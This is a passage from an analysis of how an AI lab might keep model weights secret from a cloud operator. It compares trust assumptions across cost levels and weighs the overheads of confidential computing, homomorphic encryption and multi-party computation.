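| Premise | In principle | With today's products | At a price a lab would pay |
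|---|---|---|---|
| The weights must be readable somewhere | False for rented machines | True for frontier models | True for frontier models |
| Someone else made the device | True unless the lab makes everything itself | True | True |
| The lab knows the device only through the maker's keys | False | False if lab staff can visit and register the device | False at a dedicated site, true for ordinary cloud machines |
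| The holder can attack the device | Probably true | True | True, though guards or seals could make success unlikely |
| The supplier of power and network can stop the work | True | True | True at each site, though another site could take over |

In principle, a lab could keep a finished model secret without trusting the operator, but it would still have to trust whoever made its own small encrypting device. With today's products, it has to trust the accelerator's maker and, to some degree, anyone who can physically reach the server.

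Protecting a large model on eight Blackwell GPUs reduced serving speed by about 3 percent in Asad and Grunseid's tests. Price matters most for homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation. If either technique slowed serving by a factor of 1,000, a lab that now needs ten servers would need 10,000 to produce the same output. Even a lab with good reason to fear its operator would do better to spend that money on a guarded building.

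The slowdown from encrypted inference could shrink quickly. You et al. ran BERT-Base about 24 times as fast as the figure they cite for an earlier system, on the same type of GPU. More gains of that size would make encrypted inference practical for small models long before it was practical for trillion-parameter ones. Most recent progress has been in hiding the prompts, so a lab should watch for a test that hides the weights from the server.
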